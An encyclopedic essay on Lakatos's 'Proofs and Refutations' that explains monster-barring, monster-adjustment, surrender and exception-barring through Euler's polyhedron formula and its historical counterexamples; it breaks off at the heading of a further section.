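# Monster-barring and other ways of rescuing a universal claim from counterexamples

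## A universal claim, its proof and the choices a counterexample leaves

Monster-barring means defending a general claim against a counterexample by redefining one of the claim's terms to exclude the counterexample, and saying that the term meant this all along. The philosopher Imre Lakatos named it in 1963, in a study of how mathematicians had reacted to solids that broke a well-known formula about polyhedra (solids with flat faces and straight edges, such as cubes and pyramids). He compared it with several other responses to counterexamples and thought some were better than others.

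A universal claim states that every case of a given kind has a given property. Logicians write it as "for every x, if x is P, then x is Q". "Every mammal bears live young" has this form, with P for "mammal" and Q for "bears live young". A counterexample is a case that is P but not Q, such as the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. Because the platypus is a mammal, the claim implies that it bears live young, which it does not. The thousands of mammals that do bear live young cannot outweigh it, since the claim is about every mammal. An egg-laying hen is not a counterexample, because the claim concerns only mammals. A defender who can exclude a case from P therefore stops it from being a counterexample.

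Three statements cannot all be true: every mammal bears live young, the platypus is a mammal, and the platypus does not bear live young. Logic alone does not determine which is false. Defenders of the claim can change the claim itself, by dropping it or by confining it to mammals other than the platypus and its relatives. They can change what P or Q means, for example by applying "mammal" only to animals that give birth, or by counting young that hatch soon after laying as "live young". They can redescribe the case without changing the meanings, calling the supposed egg a newborn in an unusually tough membrane. Or they can question an assumption that connects the claim with the case, such as a naturalist's assumption that a platypus laid the eggs found in a platypus burrow. In the natural sciences this last reply is nearly always available because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's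 *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, a theory usually yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses.

Most of these replies are poor for the platypus, but the same kinds of reply can be right elsewhere. People use words loosely, observers misdescribe what they see, and burrows sometimes hold another animal's eggs.

### Lakatos and his classroom

Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who left Hungary in November 1956, after the Soviet Union crushed the uprising. He wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge and in 1960 joined Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics. Popper held that a good scientific theory is one that has survived serious attempts to refute it. Lakatos wanted to show that mathematics also grows by guesses and criticism, rather than by steadily accumulating certainties. *Kneebone and Lakatos* (Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, 2025) traces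 a similar approach to two earlier, forgotten articles that the British logician G. T. Kneebone published in 1955 and 1957.

Lakatos reworked the first chapter of his 1961 thesis into a long essay, "Proofs and Refutations", which *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* printed in four instalments during 1963 and 1964. He had a contract for a book version but held it back in the hope of improving it. He decided to go ahead in the summer of 1973 but died the following February. John Worrall and Elie Zahar brought the book out in 1976. Their *Editors' Preface* (1976) says they tried to stay close to the book he had planned, with the essay as its first chapter and further material, some of it from the thesis.

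Lakatos (1963) set the argument of *Proofs and Refutations (I)* in an imaginary classroom, where a Teacher presents a conjecture and a proof, and pupils named after Greek letters attack and defend them. The pupils express the views of real mathematicians, sometimes word for word, and the footnotes give the originals. Pupil Sigma's first speech is a quotation from Leonhard Euler, and pupil Delta's outbursts against freakish solids paraphrase what Charles Hermite and Henri Poincaré wrote about freakish functions. The dialogue does not follow the historical order, and remarks made moments apart may come from sources written decades apart. Lakatos admits that his class is "rather advanced", since it immediately raises doubts that never occurred to many excellent mathematicians of the nineteenth century.

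One question that remains open about the book, according to *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is whether polyhedra are a fair sample of mathematics. Anyone can test a claim about solids by picking one up and counting its corners, but much of mathematics can't be tested this way.

### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polygon has as many edges as vertices (corners), so one number is enough to sort polygons into triangles, quadrilaterals, pentagons and so on. Euler wanted a comparable classification for solids. The number of faces will not do by itself: a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six. He therefore counted vertices (V) and edges (E) as well as faces (F), and found that

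V − E + F = 2.

For the cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for the five-sided pyramid 6 − 10 + 6 = 2. René Descartes had come very close to the formula more than a century earlier. In a manuscript of about 1639 he stated that the number of plane angles in a polyhedron (the corners of all its faces, added up) equals 2F + 2V − 4, and that it also equals twice the number of edges. Together these give 2E = 2F + 2V − 4, which simplifies to Euler's formula. According to Lakatos, Descartes never took that step because he was still thinking in terms of angles and faces.

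Euler tested the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids. In 1750 he admitted that he had no strict proof, but he thought that so many successes left no room for doubt. His claim covered all polyhedra: for every x, if x is a polyhedron, then V − E + F = 2 for x. Later writers narrowed the claim without saying so. Poincaré wrote in 1893 that Euler had proved the formula for convex polyhedra, meaning those without dents or holes, and Lakatos objects that Euler had stated it for all polyhedra. On Poincaré's version, a solid with dents or holes could not have been a counterexample to what Euler said.

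The Teacher's proof goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in 1811. It has three steps, which are easy to try on a cube.

We first imagine that the cube is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. If we cut out one face, we can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard into a network that looks like a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining the corners. Stretching bends edges and distorts faces but doesn't change how many there are, so only the missing face affects the sum, which drops from 2 to 1. It is now enough to show that the flat network has V − E + F = 1. This step depends on a lemma (an auxiliary statement that a proof relies on), which we can call the flattening lemma: any polyhedron with one face removed can be stretched flat without tearing.

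The next step is to draw diagonals until every face in the network is a triangle. Each of the cube's five remaining faces has four sides and needs one diagonal. That adds five edges and five faces, which cancel. This step relies on the triangulation lemma, that every new diagonal creates exactly one new face.

The final step removes the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle either removes one edge, so that E and F both fall by one, or removes two edges and a vertex, so that V falls by one, E by two and F by one. Either way, V − E + F stays the same. The last remaining triangle has V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The sum has not changed since the face was removed from the cube, so it was 1 for the flat network and, with that face restored, is 2 for the cube. This step needs the removal lemma: removing a triangle always follows one of these two patterns, and the process ends with one triangle.

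| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face removed, the rest flattened | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Diagonals drawn | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Last remaining triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in this procedure seems to depend on the solid being a cube, so it looks like a proof about every polyhedron, and many mathematicians took it for one. As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières wrote that all hesitation should have ended in 1811. In the classroom, Delta says that the conjecture now deserves to be called a theorem. Three other pupils each doubt one of the lemmas, and they ask the Teacher whether he is sure of them. He says that of course he is not. Alpha protests that the class has exchanged one conjecture for three. The Teacher agrees, and regards this as the advantage of having a proof, because critics now have three more places to attack.

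### Local and global counterexamples

Gamma is the first to use one of them, removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's flat network after all the diagonals have been drawn. This takes away one face but no edges or vertices, because they all belong to neighbouring triangles too. The sum changes from 8 − 17 + 10 = 1 to 8 − 17 + 9 = 0. The removal lemma allowed only two patterns and this is a third, so the lemma is false, although the cube still satisfies Euler's formula.

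Lakatos uses the example to distinguish local from global counterexamples. A local counterexample contradicts a step in the argument for a claim, whether or not it also contradicts the claim. A global counterexample contradicts the claim itself. Gamma's triangle is only local, so it counts against the proof but not against the conjecture. Gregory Currie restates the distinction in terms of premises and conclusions. In his version, a counterexample that is only local refutes a premise, and the natural response is to find another premise that serves the same purpose in the argument and isn't refuted by the same case.

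Every polyhedron except the tetrahedron (the pyramid with four triangular faces) has inner triangles in its flat network. With the removal lemma as originally worded, the argument therefore covers only the tetrahedron, which needed no proof.

The Teacher repairs the lemma by specifying that the triangles removed one by one must be *boundary* triangles. Gamma breaks this version too. He removes boundary triangles from the cube's network in a carefully chosen order, and the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex. This raises the sum to 2 and leaves two separate triangles. The Teacher could say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece, but he refuses because he thinks it would be dishonest to change his position under cover of "I meant". He admits that the lemma was wrong and replaces it with a weaker one: the triangles can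 be removed in *some* order that leaves the sum unchanged until the last triangle.

That version is harder to refute, but pupil Kappa immediately sees a drawback. The original proof gave instructions to follow, while the new lemma asserts that a suitable order exists without showing how to find it or why it should exist. Cauchy had thought the matter trivial. According to Lakatos's footnotes, nobody proved that such an order exists until 1941, when H. Reichardt did so, at least for polyhedra that satisfy the flattening lemma.

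### Surrender

Patching a lemma does not help once a case contradicts the conjecture. Alpha soon finds such a case, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F = 4. The hollow cube is also a local counterexample, because its surface is in two separate pieces and will not stretch flat after one face is removed.

Gamma tells the Teacher, "A single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten." He thinks the only decent course is to scrap the conjecture together with its proof and try something quite different. Lakatos calls this the method of surrender. Gamma is clearly right about the conjecture. It covered "all polyhedra", and the hollow cube is a polyhedron by the definition he is using, so the conjecture is false however many pyramids satisfy it.

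The Teacher accepts that the conjecture is in serious trouble but keeps the proof. By "proof" he means a thought-experiment that breaks a conjecture into lemmas, which is possible even if the conjecture is false. He compares this to Columbus, who never reached India but still found something interesting. The comparison annoys Gamma, and Alpha asks what a proof can prove if its conclusion is false.

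The Teacher later gives a better answer than the one about Columbus. If the lemmas together imply the conjecture, and the conjecture is false, then at least one lemma is false too, so the proof provides a short list of places to look for the error. The hollow cube contradicts the flattening lemma. Currie notes that if a global counterexample contradicts none of the listed lemmas, the list must be incomplete, and the argument rests on a hidden lemma, an assumption that it uses without stating. The argument also still works wherever its lemmas hold, as they do for the ordinary cube, despite Alpha's hollow solid. Surrender discards an explanation of why the formula holds for so many solids, along with the false claim that it holds for all of them.

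The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gamma as the Popperian in the discussion and reads the exchange as an early sign of Lakatos's distance from Popper, for whom a refutation was supposed to put an end to a conjecture. But Gamma has a point that the Teacher does not fully answer. An argument for a false conclusion is not a proof in the ordinary sense, and calling it a decomposition into lemmas will be little comfort to someone who relied on it as a guarantee. The Teacher has, in effect, changed the meaning of "proof" under pressure. The change is much easier to accept because he openly proposes it and does not use it to deny that the hollow cube counts against the conjecture.

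His case for keeping the proof also depends on how many solids it still covers. When the removal lemma failed in its first wording, the proof covered only the tetrahedron, and Gamma's advice would have been sound if no repair had been found. But even with the hollow cube as a counterexample, a great many solids still satisfy all three lemmas. He and Gamma agree that the hollow cube is a polyhedron.

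## Redefining the term so that the counterexample does not count

Delta denies that the hollow cube is a counterexample and calls it a monster. He argues that if a proved theorem conflicts with an alleged counterexample, we should reject the counterexample.

Gamma defines a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, and the hollow cube fits this definition. Delta replies that the definition is wrong and that a polyhedron is a surface, which can be stretched out on a blackboard. On his view, Alpha has only shown the class two polyhedra, one inside the other, each with V − E + F = 2. He adds that a pregnant woman does not refute the thesis that human beings have one head. Alpha asks whether Delta dares to claim that he had always meant a surface.

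This is monster-barring, and Delta goes on to do it several more times.

### Counterexamples and definitions in turn

Gamma's definition, Lakatos's Definition 1, was the usual one. Adrien-Marie Legendre gave it in almost the same words in 1794, and Euler's was similar. The hollow cube also had a real model, which the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier found in 1812–13 in a friend's mineral collection, where some transparent crystals had an opaque crystal inside them. Johann Hessel, a German mineralogist, rediscovered it twenty years later in cubes of lead sulphide enclosed in calcium fluoride.

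Delta's Definition 2, that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, comes from de Jonquières, who defended Cauchy's proof. He told the French Academy in 1890 that Lhuilier's object was really a pair of polyhedra, because a point could not move continuously over its whole surface.

Alpha accepts Definition 2 and finds two connected surfaces that break the formula. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge have 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces, and two that touch at one vertex have 7 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces. Both give 3. Lhuilier had missed them, and Hessel published them in 1832. Delta replies that he did not mean just any system of polygons, and offers Definition 3. In a polyhedron, exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and one can get from the inside of any polygon to the inside of any other without crossing an edge at a vertex. This excludes both pairs, because four faces meet at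 the shared edge of the first, and the only route between the tetrahedra in the second passes through their shared vertex. August Möbius introduced this definition in 1865 to exclude such pairs. Lakatos complains that modern textbooks reprint it without explaining its purpose.

The Teacher then asks for a case that meets even the strictest of these definitions. Gamma offers the "urchin", a spiky solid with twelve faces, each a five-pointed star of the kind one draws without lifting the pen. The star's five edges cross, but only its five tips count as vertices. The solid has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = −6. Johannes Kepler described it in 1619, and in 1809 the French mathematician Louis Poinsot pointed out that it breaks Euler's formula.

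Exactly two stars meet at every edge, so Definition 3 admits the urchin. Delta therefore redefines "polygon". Definition 4 requires that exactly two edges meet at every vertex and that the edges have no other points in common. A star fails the second condition because its edges cross. Gamma thinks this condition has nothing to do with being a polygon, since the edges cross only because the star is drawn flat. If one built it out of wooden rods, one could lift them slightly apart at the crossings. Delta asks what the area of a star is supposed to be. He seems to think there can be no answer, but A. L. F. Meister had proposed one around 1770. Meister's method is to join any point to the ends of every edge and add up the areas of the resulting triangles, counting a triangle as negative if its edge runs the other way round the point. The total is the same whichever point one chooses.

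The class leaves the stars undecided, and Alpha produces a picture frame with mitred corners, also from Lhuilier's paper, whose faces are all ordinary quadrilaterals. It has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. Delta asks the class to imagine a point in the opening of the frame, which he calls the tunnel. Every plane through that point cuts the frame in two separate polygons. He says that with a genuine polyhedron, at least one plane through any point in space produces a single polygon. This is Definition 5, which also comes from de Jonquières. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel, and wonders whether de Jonquières realised this.

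Alpha walks out, complaining that the concept of a polyhedron seems to have "as many 'hidden' clauses as there are counterexamples." Gamma stays and offers a cylinder. It has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces (top, bottom and jacket), which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Two faces meet at each edge, and the requirement that exactly two edges meet at every vertex cannot fail because there are no vertices. Delta protests that an edge has two vertices, and the Teacher asks whether this is Definition 6.

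| Counterexample | Who noticed it | V − E + F | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube inside a cube | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, and these are two |
| Tetrahedra sharing an edge | Hessel, 1832 | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at every edge |
| Tetrahedra sharing a vertex | Hessel, 1832 | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | One can cross between any two faces without passing through a vertex |
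| Urchin | Poinsot, 1809 | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a polygon do not cross |
| Picture frame | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point, some plane cuts a polyhedron in one polygon |
| Cylinder | Gamma, in the dialogue | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | An edge has two vertices |

The Teacher congratulates Delta on his skill but rejects the method, which he says can eliminate any counterexample by a "sometimes deft but always *ad hoc* redefinition" of "polyhedron", of the terms that define it, or of the terms that define those. Delta has redefined terms at all three levels, changing "polyhedron" to exclude the nested cubes, the twins and the frame, "polygon" to exclude the urchin, and "edge" to exclude the cylinder.

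### The definition that no solid can contradict

Alpha loses patience well before he leaves. After the twin tetrahedra come up, he asks why Delta doesn't settle the dispute for ever by simply defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. He calls this the Perfect Definition, and Kappa names it Definition P.

The claim had the form "for every x, if x is P, then x is Q". Definition P puts the same property in both places: for every system of polygons, if V − E + F = 2, then V − E + F = 2. No solid can contradict this, and nobody can learn anything about a solid from it. Under Euler's claim, someone who knew that a polyhedron had 8 vertices and 6 faces could work out that it had 12 edges. Under Definition P, they would have to count the edges before they knew that it was a polyhedron, so they could not use the formula to find the number of edges. People would also still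 want to know why the cube satisfies the formula and the picture frame does not, but they would have to phrase it as a question about which solids are polyhedra.

Some mathematicians came close to proposing this seriously. Ludwig Schläfli accepted star-polyhedra in general, but in 1852 he rejected the urchin as not genuine because it does not satisfy V − E + F = 2. In 1860 Richard Baltzer suggested that solids that break the formula needed a special name because they were not genuine polyhedra. He cited Hessel as a precedent, which Lakatos calls unfair. Hessel had used "Eulerian" only as a short label for the polyhedra that satisfy the formula, and he still called the others polyhedra.

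Delta's own definitions are better than this, because anyone can check whether exactly two faces meet at every edge of a solid without knowing the value of V − E + F. That is why Alpha and Gamma could keep finding counterexamples. But Delta adds a clause only when a solid breaks the formula. If he kept doing this, the solids he still admitted might eventually have little in common except that they satisfy the formula.

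### Monster-adjustment

Rho, another pupil, accepts that the urchin is a polyhedron but says the others have miscounted it. He says its faces are 60 ordinary triangles, not stars. It then has 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Lakatos uses the term monster-adjustment for redescribing a counterexample so that it agrees with the claim.

Both counts describe the same model. The urchin looks like a dodecahedron (a solid with twelve pentagonal faces) with a five-sided spike on each face. Rho counts the parts of the surface one can touch. The twelve spikes have five triangular sides each, which gives 60 triangles. There are 32 vertices, 12 at the tips and 20 at the bases of the spikes, and 90 edges, 60 up the sides of the spikes and 30 around their bases. Kepler had noticed that the triangles form groups of five, each group lying in one plane around a pentagon hidden under a spike.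 If each group, together with its hidden pentagon, counts as a single star-shaped face, then each edge runs straight from tip to tip, and the corners at the bases are only places where edges cross.

"Monsters don't exist, only monstrous interpretations," Rho says. De Jonquières made the same argument about the urchin in 1890, and Poinsot seems to have come to accept it. In 1809 Poinsot had listed star-polyhedra as exceptions to Euler's formula, but in 1858 he wrote that the formula held for every polyhedron, including star-polyhedra. His only hint of an explanation was that the whole theory could be reduced to polyhedra with triangular faces. Lakatos remarks that scientists had no accepted way of announcing such a change of mind. J. C. Becker moved in the opposite direction, seeing only triangles in 1869 and recognising the stars five years later.

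Alpha has a good answer to Rho: he accepts both descriptions, but points out that one of them still contradicts the conjecture. To succeed, Rho must show that the star description is illegitimate, and for that he would need something like Delta's ban on polygons with crossing edges. So monster-adjustment saves the claim here only if it is combined with monster-barring.

The picture frame shows how much freedom a defender can gain by redescribing a counterexample. If we ignore the diagonal lines at its mitred corners, the front becomes one ring-shaped face and so does the back. The same frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. A defender who can wait until after counting to decide which lines are edges can rescue the formula from many solids.

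But some counterexamples are mistakes. Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, accepts that monster-adjustment may be the best remedy when the monster is only a misreading, and warns that in other cases it hides a deeper problem with the conjecture. Someone who counts only what a drawing of a cube shows will get 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, and the right response is to point out that the drawing hides part of the cube. We know about the hidden part without relying on Euler's formula, but Rho has no comparable reason for preferring the triangles.

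### "No true Scotsman"

Monster-barring is just as common outside mathematics. Aberdein compares it with a move that the philosopher Antony Flew discussed in 1975. A man believes that no Scotsman takes sugar with his porridge. When someone shows him a Scotsman who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman does, and carries on as if he had been right from the start.

Like Delta, the man keeps his claim almost word for word but narrows what it covers. (The equivalent of monster-adjustment would be to insist that the white stuff in the bowl was salt.) Delta's move is easier to defend for two reasons. The meaning of "polyhedron" was less settled than that of "Scotsman", which everyone roughly understood and which had nothing to do with breakfast. Delta also gives a criterion each time, whereas the man only adds the word "true". If he had said that a true Scotsman is one who grew up in Scotland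 with Scottish parents, we could look for such a person who puts sugar on his porridge. If the sugar is the only thing that disqualifies anyone, he has made his claim true by definition, as Definition P does for the claim about polyhedra.

### What can be said for Delta

Delta denies that he is contracting the concept of a polyhedron and says that Alpha and Gamma are expanding it. The definitions of Euler and Legendre contradict him on the hollow cube, since they cover any solid with flat faces. But a written definition does not always capture what people have in mind. According to Lakatos, Cauchy was unable to imagine a polyhedron that one could not inflate into a ball, so he would hardly have thought that his proof was about picture frames. Euclid defined the cube, the pyramid and the prism but not polyhedra in general. The Teacher admits that he gave no definition either, and that he assumed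 everyone could tell a polyhedron from something else.

If usage and definitions disagree, mathematicians can't settle the matter by asking what the word always meant. They have to decide what it should mean from now on. On Aberdein's reading of the history, mathematicians gradually discovered that they had not understood what a polyhedron was when they started looking for a proof. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, note that the search led to new definitions of most of the concepts in the conjecture. Changing a definition after a counterexample therefore can't be a fault in itself, or all of mathematics would be faulty.

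A pupil called Eta defends monster-barring for another reason. At school he read that brilliant mathematicians had proved Euler's theorem to be generally valid, and that it nevertheless had exceptions. The statement about exceptions comes almost verbatim from Hessel's 1832 paper. Eta reasonably found this combination intolerable, because a universal claim with an exception is false. He examined the exceptions, decided that none of them was a true polyhedron, and so got rid of what he calls the "chaotic coexistence of theorems and exceptions". Alpha replies that this explains why Eta bars monsters but doesn't excuse it, since giving up the theorem would end the chaos just as well. Eta asks why he should give up a proof when he can see nothing wrong with it.

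The hollow cube contradicts the flattening lemma, as Eta could have discovered by trying to stretch one. His reply would have been fair if he had checked the proof and found no flaw, because someone who has a sound proof that all polyhedra satisfy the formula is entitled to conclude that a solid which does not satisfy it is not a polyhedron.

Almost every mathematician now accepts at least one such exclusion, that of 1 from the prime numbers. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The words "greater than 1" look like monster-barring, and some mathematicians of earlier centuries did count 1 as prime. Excluding it protects the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, 12 could be written as 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on.

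Mathematicians can openly admit that "prime" did not always exclude 1, and that they exclude it for convenience, because otherwise they would have to write "primes other than 1" in many theorems. The exclusion removes only one number, which is unlike all the others because it divides everything and multiplying by it changes nothing. The theorem still applies to every other number. If someone found two different prime factorisations of 360, the definition of a prime would not save the theorem.

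### Why people bar monsters

The word "monster" comes from Henri Poincaré, who applied it to functions. Mathematicians had long assumed that a continuous curve, one without jumps, must have a definite slope except at a few isolated corners, and André-Marie Ampère published a supposed proof of this in 1806. In the 1830s Bernard Bolzano constructed a continuous function that has no slope anywhere, but he did not publish it. Karl Weierstrass presented another in an 1872 lecture. Its graph is a wave covered in smaller waves, which are covered in still smaller ones, so it never looks smooth however far one zooms in. Poincaré complained that people now invented such functions only to find fault with the reasoning of earlier generations.

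Aberdein attributes reactions like this to the mathematicians' intuitions. Weierstrass's function and the picture frame are monsters because they violate expectations that people learned from a particular mathematical culture, though as mathematical objects they are no stranger than any others. Those expectations can change. Relatives of Weierstrass's function are now familiar as fractals, which computers routinely draw.

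The sociologist David Bloor proposed a more specific cause in his 1978 article "Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus", which Aberdein summarises. Bloor used the anthropologist Mary Douglas's classification of societies by how sharply they separate themselves from outsiders and how strictly they rank their members. Groups with a strong boundary and little ranking tend to divide the world into a good inside and a corrupt outside, and to expel anomalies. Bloor thought monster-barring was the mathematical form of this habit and associated it with the corporate universities of the eighteenth century. He expected hierarchical societies to reclassify anomalies as special exceptions, and competitive ones to welcome them as opportunities. By his account, the Prussian university system had become competitive by about 1840.

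John Worrall, one of the editors of Lakatos's book, replied the following year that people in the same surroundings often do mathematics very differently. Poincaré had said this of Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand, who went to the same school and had the same education and influences. Worrall also objected that Bloor relied on the monster-barrers' disgust, which is not essential to the method. Aberdein agrees that the disgust is not essential but doubts that it is irrelevant. Hermite's horror at functions without derivatives survives only in a private letter, and he might have been more guarded in print.

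Aberdein adds, in Bloor's defence, that Douglas later allowed for individuals who react against their culture. This makes the theory harder to refute but weaker, because a mathematician who behaves unlike his surroundings can now count as rebelling against them. The dates in Lakatos's footnotes give Bloor little support either. Möbius published his definition against the twin tetrahedra in 1865, and de Jonquières was still barring monsters in 1890, though neither worked at a Prussian university. Even if Bloor were right about the cause, we would still have to judge the definitions, because a mathematician might adopt a good definition out of dislike for outsiders.

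### How mathematicians justify a definition

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, examines which of the reasons mathematicians give for their definitions are good. She shares Lakatos's low opinion of monster-barring and monster-adjustment as ways of dealing with counterexamples. The defender chooses the new meaning without considering how to prove the claim, and so doesn't know whether the claim is true even under that meaning. Delta, for example, met another counterexample after every definition from the second to the fifth. Lakatos preferred definitions that mathematicians adopt because the proof of a valuable conjecture needs them.

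Werndl accepts that this is a good reason but not that it is the only important one. She studied the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and found that only one of them had come from the needs of a proof. Mathematicians justify definitions in other ways too. Some definitions make precise an informal idea that helps us to understand the natural world. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which is the one that a proof required, also does this, because it expresses how much information a system can produce on average at each step. Other definitions are equivalent to a condition that people already care about. For example, a power series is an endless sum that converges only within a certain distance of a central point, and textbooks often define this distance by an equivalent formula that shows how to calculate it. Others remove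 a superfluous condition from an older definition, as when mathematicians noticed that three of the four conditions for a certain family of sets imply the fourth.

Werndl also found people giving the wrong reason for a good definition. A Bernoulli system behaves like an endless series of independent throws of a die. Mathematicians adopted one definition of such systems because it was equivalent to an older one and easier to work with. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar later presented the definition as a description of what randomness is, but Werndl shows that their description does not match the definition.

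Delta's definitions can be in the same position. A definition may be useful even if "This is what I always meant" is false. De Jonquières defined a polyhedron as a surface to exclude a crystal that was a counterexample, but the definition also suits topologists, who are interested in surfaces anyway and don't mind what is inside.

### Telling a reasonable redefinition from an evasive one

A defender who says "I always meant this" is making a statement about the past that we can often check. Delta's statement is false of Euler and Legendre, who wrote about solids. If he instead proposed to use the word differently from now on, he could keep his definition, but he would have to admit that the earlier claim was false. The Teacher did this when his lemma about boundary triangles failed. The admission matters because other people may have relied on the claim in its earlier sense.

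Suppose we also give the new definition and a box of unfamiliar solids to someone who has never heard of Euler's formula, and ask them to pick out the polyhedra. Definition 3 would only require them to look at the edges, but under Definition P they would have to compute V − E + F for every solid, and would then learn nothing new from the formula about the ones they had picked. The man with the porridge has the same difficulty if he has to watch people eat before he knows which of them are Scotsmen.

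It also helps to ask whether anyone would want the definition if the counterexample had never turned up. Werndl's kinds of justification are useful here. Topologists would still want to define polyhedra as surfaces, but it is hard to see why anyone would want a rule about planes through arbitrary points except to exclude picture frames. That rule also excludes some dented solids that are not counterexamples, whereas leaving 1 out of the primes excludes only 1.

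Finally, a definition can lead people to stop studying the case it excludes. Delta says he is losing interest in monsters. Gamma thinks that anyone who wants to understand ordinary polyhedra should study their "lunatic fringe", as doctors learn about healthy bodies from sick ones. Gamma was right here, because the picture frame's value of 0 later helped mathematicians classify surfaces, and they could not have used it if everyone had followed Delta and stopped looking at frames. But a definition need not have this effect, since number theorists exclude 1 from the primes and still study it.

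These tests sometimes give conflicting results, and most of them are matters of degree. A redefinition fails outright only if nobody can apply it without first checking whether the claim holds, because then there is no claim left to defend. Delta was wrong to say that he had meant Definition 3 all along, but it can be applied without that check, and Lakatos found it still in print a century after Möbius.

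## Accepting the counterexample and restricting the claim

Beta, another pupil in Lakatos's classroom, finds some of Delta's arguments silly but sees something reasonable in them. Delta's rules about edges and tunnels do separate many of the solids that satisfy Euler's formula from many that don't. Beta wants to keep such rules but drop the claim that they state what "polyhedron" always meant. He grants that the picture frame is a polyhedron and that the formula fails for it, so the claim about all polyhedra is false. He then looks for a narrower claim that is true, and calls his method exception-barring.

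Euler's claim was that every polyhedron satisfies the formula. Beta restricts the claim to polyhedra without tunnels. Delta keeps the wording but stops counting solids with tunnels as polyhedra. They now assert the formula for exactly the same solids, so any new solid that refutes one of them refutes the other. They still disagree about whether the frame is a counterexample. As Werndl points out, a monster-barrer denies that such cases are actual counterexamples, and an exception-barrer does not. Readers can see Beta's restriction in the theorem itself, but they would have to look up Delta's definition of a polyhedron to find his.

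Beta objects to the word "monster" because calling a solid a monster amounts to deciding not to study it. He also dislikes "counterexample", which he thinks makes people like Gamma panic and throw away good proofs, so he prefers "exception". The pupil Sigma agrees and quotes Bérard, a French author writing in 1818–19, who believed that some propositions rest on true principles but admit exceptions in certain cases. Delta and Alpha, who have disagreed about nearly everything, both find this view unacceptable.

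Beta also rejects it. He considers a universal claim with an exception false, but it may be "hopefully false", meaning that it can be made true by adding a clause that states the exceptions. He borrows his next words from the introduction to Cauchy's 1821 textbook. Cauchy wrote that most formulae hold only under certain conditions, and by determining these "I make all uncertainty disappear." Cauchy had presented his proof about polyhedra ten years earlier.

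### Excluding one kind of exception at a time

The Teacher asks Beta which polyhedra his theorem covers. Beta answers that V − E + F = 2 holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, which excludes the nested cubes and the picture frame. He says he is sure, but when the Teacher mentions the twin tetrahedra, he apologises and adds that the polyhedra must not have "multiple structure" either. This is piecemeal exclusion, in which a defender excludes each kind of exception as it turns up.

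The Teacher prefers restricting the claim to both monster-barring and surrender, because it at least improves the conjecture. But he asks how Beta can know that he has listed every exception. Beta challenges him to name another, and Alpha brings up the urchin and Gamma the cylinder. The Teacher says he didn't need either example. Each version of the claim excluded only the counterexample that had just come up, so the list could be missing a kind of exception that nobody had thought of yet.

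Lhuilier made the same mistake as Beta in his paper of 1812–13, where he claimed that Euler's theorem was true of all polyhedra, convex or not, except for those he listed. Joseph Gergonne, who edited the journal, commented that these seemed to be the only exceptions that could occur. But Lhuilier had missed the twin tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later. Lakatos finds it remarkable that Gergonne, who took a lively interest in methodology, trusted such a list. He compares this to the belief that scientists can list every possible explanation of a phenomenon and prove one by eliminating the others, a method that works only if the list includes the true explanation.

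Lists of exceptions are also easy to overlook. Just after submitting his paper, Hessel came across Lhuilier's and found that most of his results were already in print. He decided not to withdraw his paper, because recent authors were still ignoring the exceptions. One of them was August Crelle, the editor of the journal to which Hessel had sent it, who claimed in his 1826–27 textbook to prove Euler's theorem for all polyhedra. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen complained that textbooks and lectures always included restrictions on the theorem but never the real reason for them.

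A defender who doesn't know why the claim fails for the counterexamples can easily exclude too much. Suppose the picture frame has a small cube-shaped hollow inside its wood. Beta excludes it both for its tunnel and for its cavity. But it has 24 vertices, 44 edges and 22 faces, and 24 − 44 + 22 = 2, so the claim holds for it. The cavity raises the sum by 2, which cancels the reduction of 2 from the tunnel.

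In 1717 Newton recommended something like piecemeal exclusion for natural science. He wrote that if no exceptions occur, we may state a conclusion generally, and if one turns up later, we may begin to state the conclusion with that exception. The advice is sensible if we treat every conclusion as provisional, but Beta got into trouble because he called each version of the claim perfect.

### Retreating to a safe domain

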